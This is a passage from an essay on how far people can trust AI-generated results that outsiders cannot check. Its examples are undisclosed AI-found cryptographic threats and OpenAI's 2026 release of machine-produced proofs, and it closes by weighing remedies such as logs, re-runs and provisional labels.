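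Its other advice applies whether or not someone improves the attack, though it predicts that someone soon will. It advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. Stopping the move would leave them with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

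### The discoveries that officials won't describe

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's publication, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA did not explain what the discoveries were.

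Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the next day that there had been a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's research. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He also said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner, so the two agencies are not independent sources. His statement that the discovery was valid would be much stronger evidence if British cryptographers had repeated the analysis than if they had relied on the NSA's.

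People can still reasonably act on the warning, because the main advice hardly depends on the discovery. CIRG recommended the same change based on published evidence, and adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. If the discovery turns out to be minor, organizations that hurried will have paid somewhat more for a change they had to make anyway.

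The secrecy is a bigger problem when officials use the discovery to justify further action. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any suggestion that the deadlines are optional. In its new guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods, some of which many websites rely on. It doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods, and none were approved for those systems to begin with. A website owner who reads the list can't tell whether the NSA based it on the discovery or on an old policy.

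The NSA's history gives reasons both to trust the agency and to doubt it. In the 1970s outsiders suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the Data Encryption Standard, whose design criteria were secret. In 1994 an IBM designer revealed that the criteria protected the cipher against a powerful attack that academics had published only around 1990. But in 2014 NIST withdrew its support for a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested that the agency had built a back door into it.

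Officials could make this claim easier to trust without publishing the method. They could name outside experts who had checked it, set a date for publication, and release a digital fingerprint of the full report so that later readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. If the discovery were a practical way to factor large numbers, they could publish the factors of a well-known challenge number that nobody has factored. Anyone could check the answer without knowing how it was found, as with Frank Nelson Cole's multiplication in 1903. However, publishing the factors would tell adversaries where to look, and this approach wouldn't work for an attack that needs too much computing power to run.

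### What OpenAI announced and what it released

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It had not published the proofs, so mathematicians could not check them and could only judge the claim by OpenAI's record, which included the Navier–Stokes proof from two weeks earlier.

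OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but the mathematicians set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, the members have signed nothing that limits their public statements.

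AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then recommends what they should do if they continue. OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October, and said it had drawn on this advice.

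| Recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish prompts and a summary of its reasoning for each result | An unnamed internal model, with ten summaries |
| State the time and cost of each result | An average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for many results, with more to follow |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of attempts |
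| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository, while it looked at alternatives |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | A promise of workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of these problems and special cases of another 27 percent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6 percent of its attempts. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate apparently depends heavily on which problems the company counts. Readers could not have worked out either rate from the manuscripts alone.

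Forty-two percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day, faster than most journals do, but the episode illustrates the risk of building on unchecked work. If each result in a chain of ten has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

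The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its statement (AHM 2026) says the company ignored the advisory group's opening request, and calls the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. The claim about the request is accurate, since OpenAI followed parts of the group's advice but did not stop testing problems on unreleased models. However, OpenAI's conduct is not evidence that its theorems are false.

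Other mathematicians found ideas they could use. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognizes a technique from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems and calls them "deeply creative". His reaction is encouraging because an expert could follow at least part of the argument and identify the human work behind it. But it is a first impression from the days after the release, so it doesn't show that the proofs are correct.

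### Does science already rely on trust?

The demand that outsiders be able to check everything may seem unfair, because scientists don't meet it themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), citing a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work behind it. He argued that it can be rational to believe something on evidence that only others have, and that someone who refused to rely on others would have fewer and less well-founded beliefs.

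Some instruments are also unique. No other laboratory can repeat the Large Hadron Collider's experiments, but physicists still accepted that it had found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI company could argue that its internal model is a similar instrument and that people should treat its results the same way.

The comparison overlooks that physicists' trust in a unique collider rests partly on rivals who can contradict a result and named people who have to answer for it. Two separate teams, using different detectors at the same collider, found the boson. In 2011 another experiment, OPERA, seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. The team asked other physicists to look for a mistake and eventually traced the result partly to a loose optical cable. A rival experiment in the same laboratory measured neutrinos at the normal speed, and OPERA's spokesperson resigned.

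AI companies have some of this already. They compete, and a company that found an error in a rival's famous proof would have good reason to publish it. Rivals can also test a claim by trying the same problem with a different model, which doesn't require anyone to release anything. But they can't inspect each other's training data, searches or failed attempts. A language model also has no reputation to lose, so a person or an institution has to be accountable for its work.

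### How the proposals compare

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) makes accountability a condition of authorship. On this view, AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The human scientists must oversee the agents carefully, disclose what they contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

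Handling a claim that no one can reproduce is harder when the human doesn't understand the result. AGMAI notes that authors in mathematics should understand and verify their arguments, and that AI now produces arguments nobody can answer for in this way. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly object that every publication system assumes the author has already checked the work. If a researcher can produce more than they can review, refereeing does not replace the author's missing check.

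Someone who can't follow every step of an argument can still take responsibility for the prompts, the number of attempts, the wording of the formal statement, and correcting errors promptly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the three manuscripts. But an author who can't explain an argument should say so in the paper.

Mandatory logs and code would help auditors, as Luo and colleagues' tests showed, but they are less useful for very large runs. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 760 years without a break to read the roughly 100 billion words behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Publishing the full log of an attack on encryption could also show others how to carry it out.

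Confidential re-runs would help where companies have good reasons not to publish a model or its logs. For OpenAI's October release, outside researchers could choose 50 solved and 50 unsolved problems at random and re-run the same version of the model on them. Leech and colleagues estimate a rough cost of 100 to 1,000 dollars per result, so re-running all 100 problems would cost between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars. The results would indicate how often the model succeeds and how much luck was involved. The company would have to keep the original version, because a newer one might have been trained on the published solutions.

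A re-run would not show that a proof was correct, and the public would have to trust whoever ran it. AGMAI's arrangement is a good model because its members take no money from the companies and can criticize them openly. Similar access to logs and training records could help settle disputes such as Buckmaster's.

Funded replication matters most for experiments, because proof assistants can't check them. Google DeepMind wants governments to open existing research facilities to people testing AI-generated hypotheses, and to invest in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of such laboratories. Google DeepMind also gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for experiments. This funds useful tests, but a company that pays for tests of its own system has an interest in the outcome. AGMAI's approach to mathematics funding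 avoids much of this problem, because companies would provide the money and existing nonprofit institutions would decide who receives it.

Checking also takes time that researchers may not have planned for. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

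Marking such claims as provisional would take the least effort and could start at once. *OpenAI Math Collection* already marks which groups of papers have a Lean proof. Mathematicians have also long built on unproven claims by stating the assumption in the theorem. For decades they published results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", so readers knew what would fail if it were false. Anyone who uses one of OpenAI's unformalized results could do the same. People forget such conditions when they repeat a result, however, so a database should track which papers depend on which claims. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends connected, curated repositories that could support this, with subject experts guiding the construction of formal libraries.

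Labels and named human contacts seem reasonable for every AI-produced claim because they are easy to provide. Logs should be the default for anything that involves data or experiments, where unreported attempts can mislead. Re-runs are worth doing mainly when a company makes claims about what its model can do. Replication money should go first to claims that people intend to act on.

### The cost of rejecting true results

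A rule against relying on irreproducible work would prevent some errors but cause others. It would have excluded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is correct, and Anthropic's attack on structured lattices, which cryptographers need to know about. It would also have excluded the ART repeats, which anyone can count.

How much evidence to demand depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and M the cost of ignoring one that turns out to be true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

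p > F/(F + M).

Suppose an organization would waste 1 million dollars if it replaced its encryption early because of a false warning, but would lose 99 million if it ignored a true one. It should replace the encryption if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1 percent. Now suppose a hospital is considering an untested drug in place of a treatment that works fairly well. If a useless drug would do nine times as much harm as a good one would do good, the hospital should be at least 90 percent sure that the drug works before using it.

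High stakes can therefore justify either a lower or a higher standard of evidence. A more serious claim needs more proof only when acting on it is the dangerous option.

The formula's weakness is that more alarming claims seem to need less evidence. A company or agency could use it to demand almost anything by citing a secret it can't share. The safeguard is to weigh all the downsides of acting, including the precedent it sets, and to prefer reversible steps. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organizations to prepare for cryptography that changes faster than they are used to. A system in which one cryptographic scheme can easily replace another is useful whatever the secret discovery turns out to be.

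Waiting for better evidence is also an option, but it can do more harm in some cases than in others. Anthropic gave cryptographers two weeks with its lattice results before publishing them. The delay did little harm because the attack was nowhere near practical. If a model had found an attack that criminals could run on a laptop, officials might have had to start replacing the affected systems before anyone outside could check the claim. They would owe the public an independent review as soon as the replacement was far enough along to make disclosure safe.
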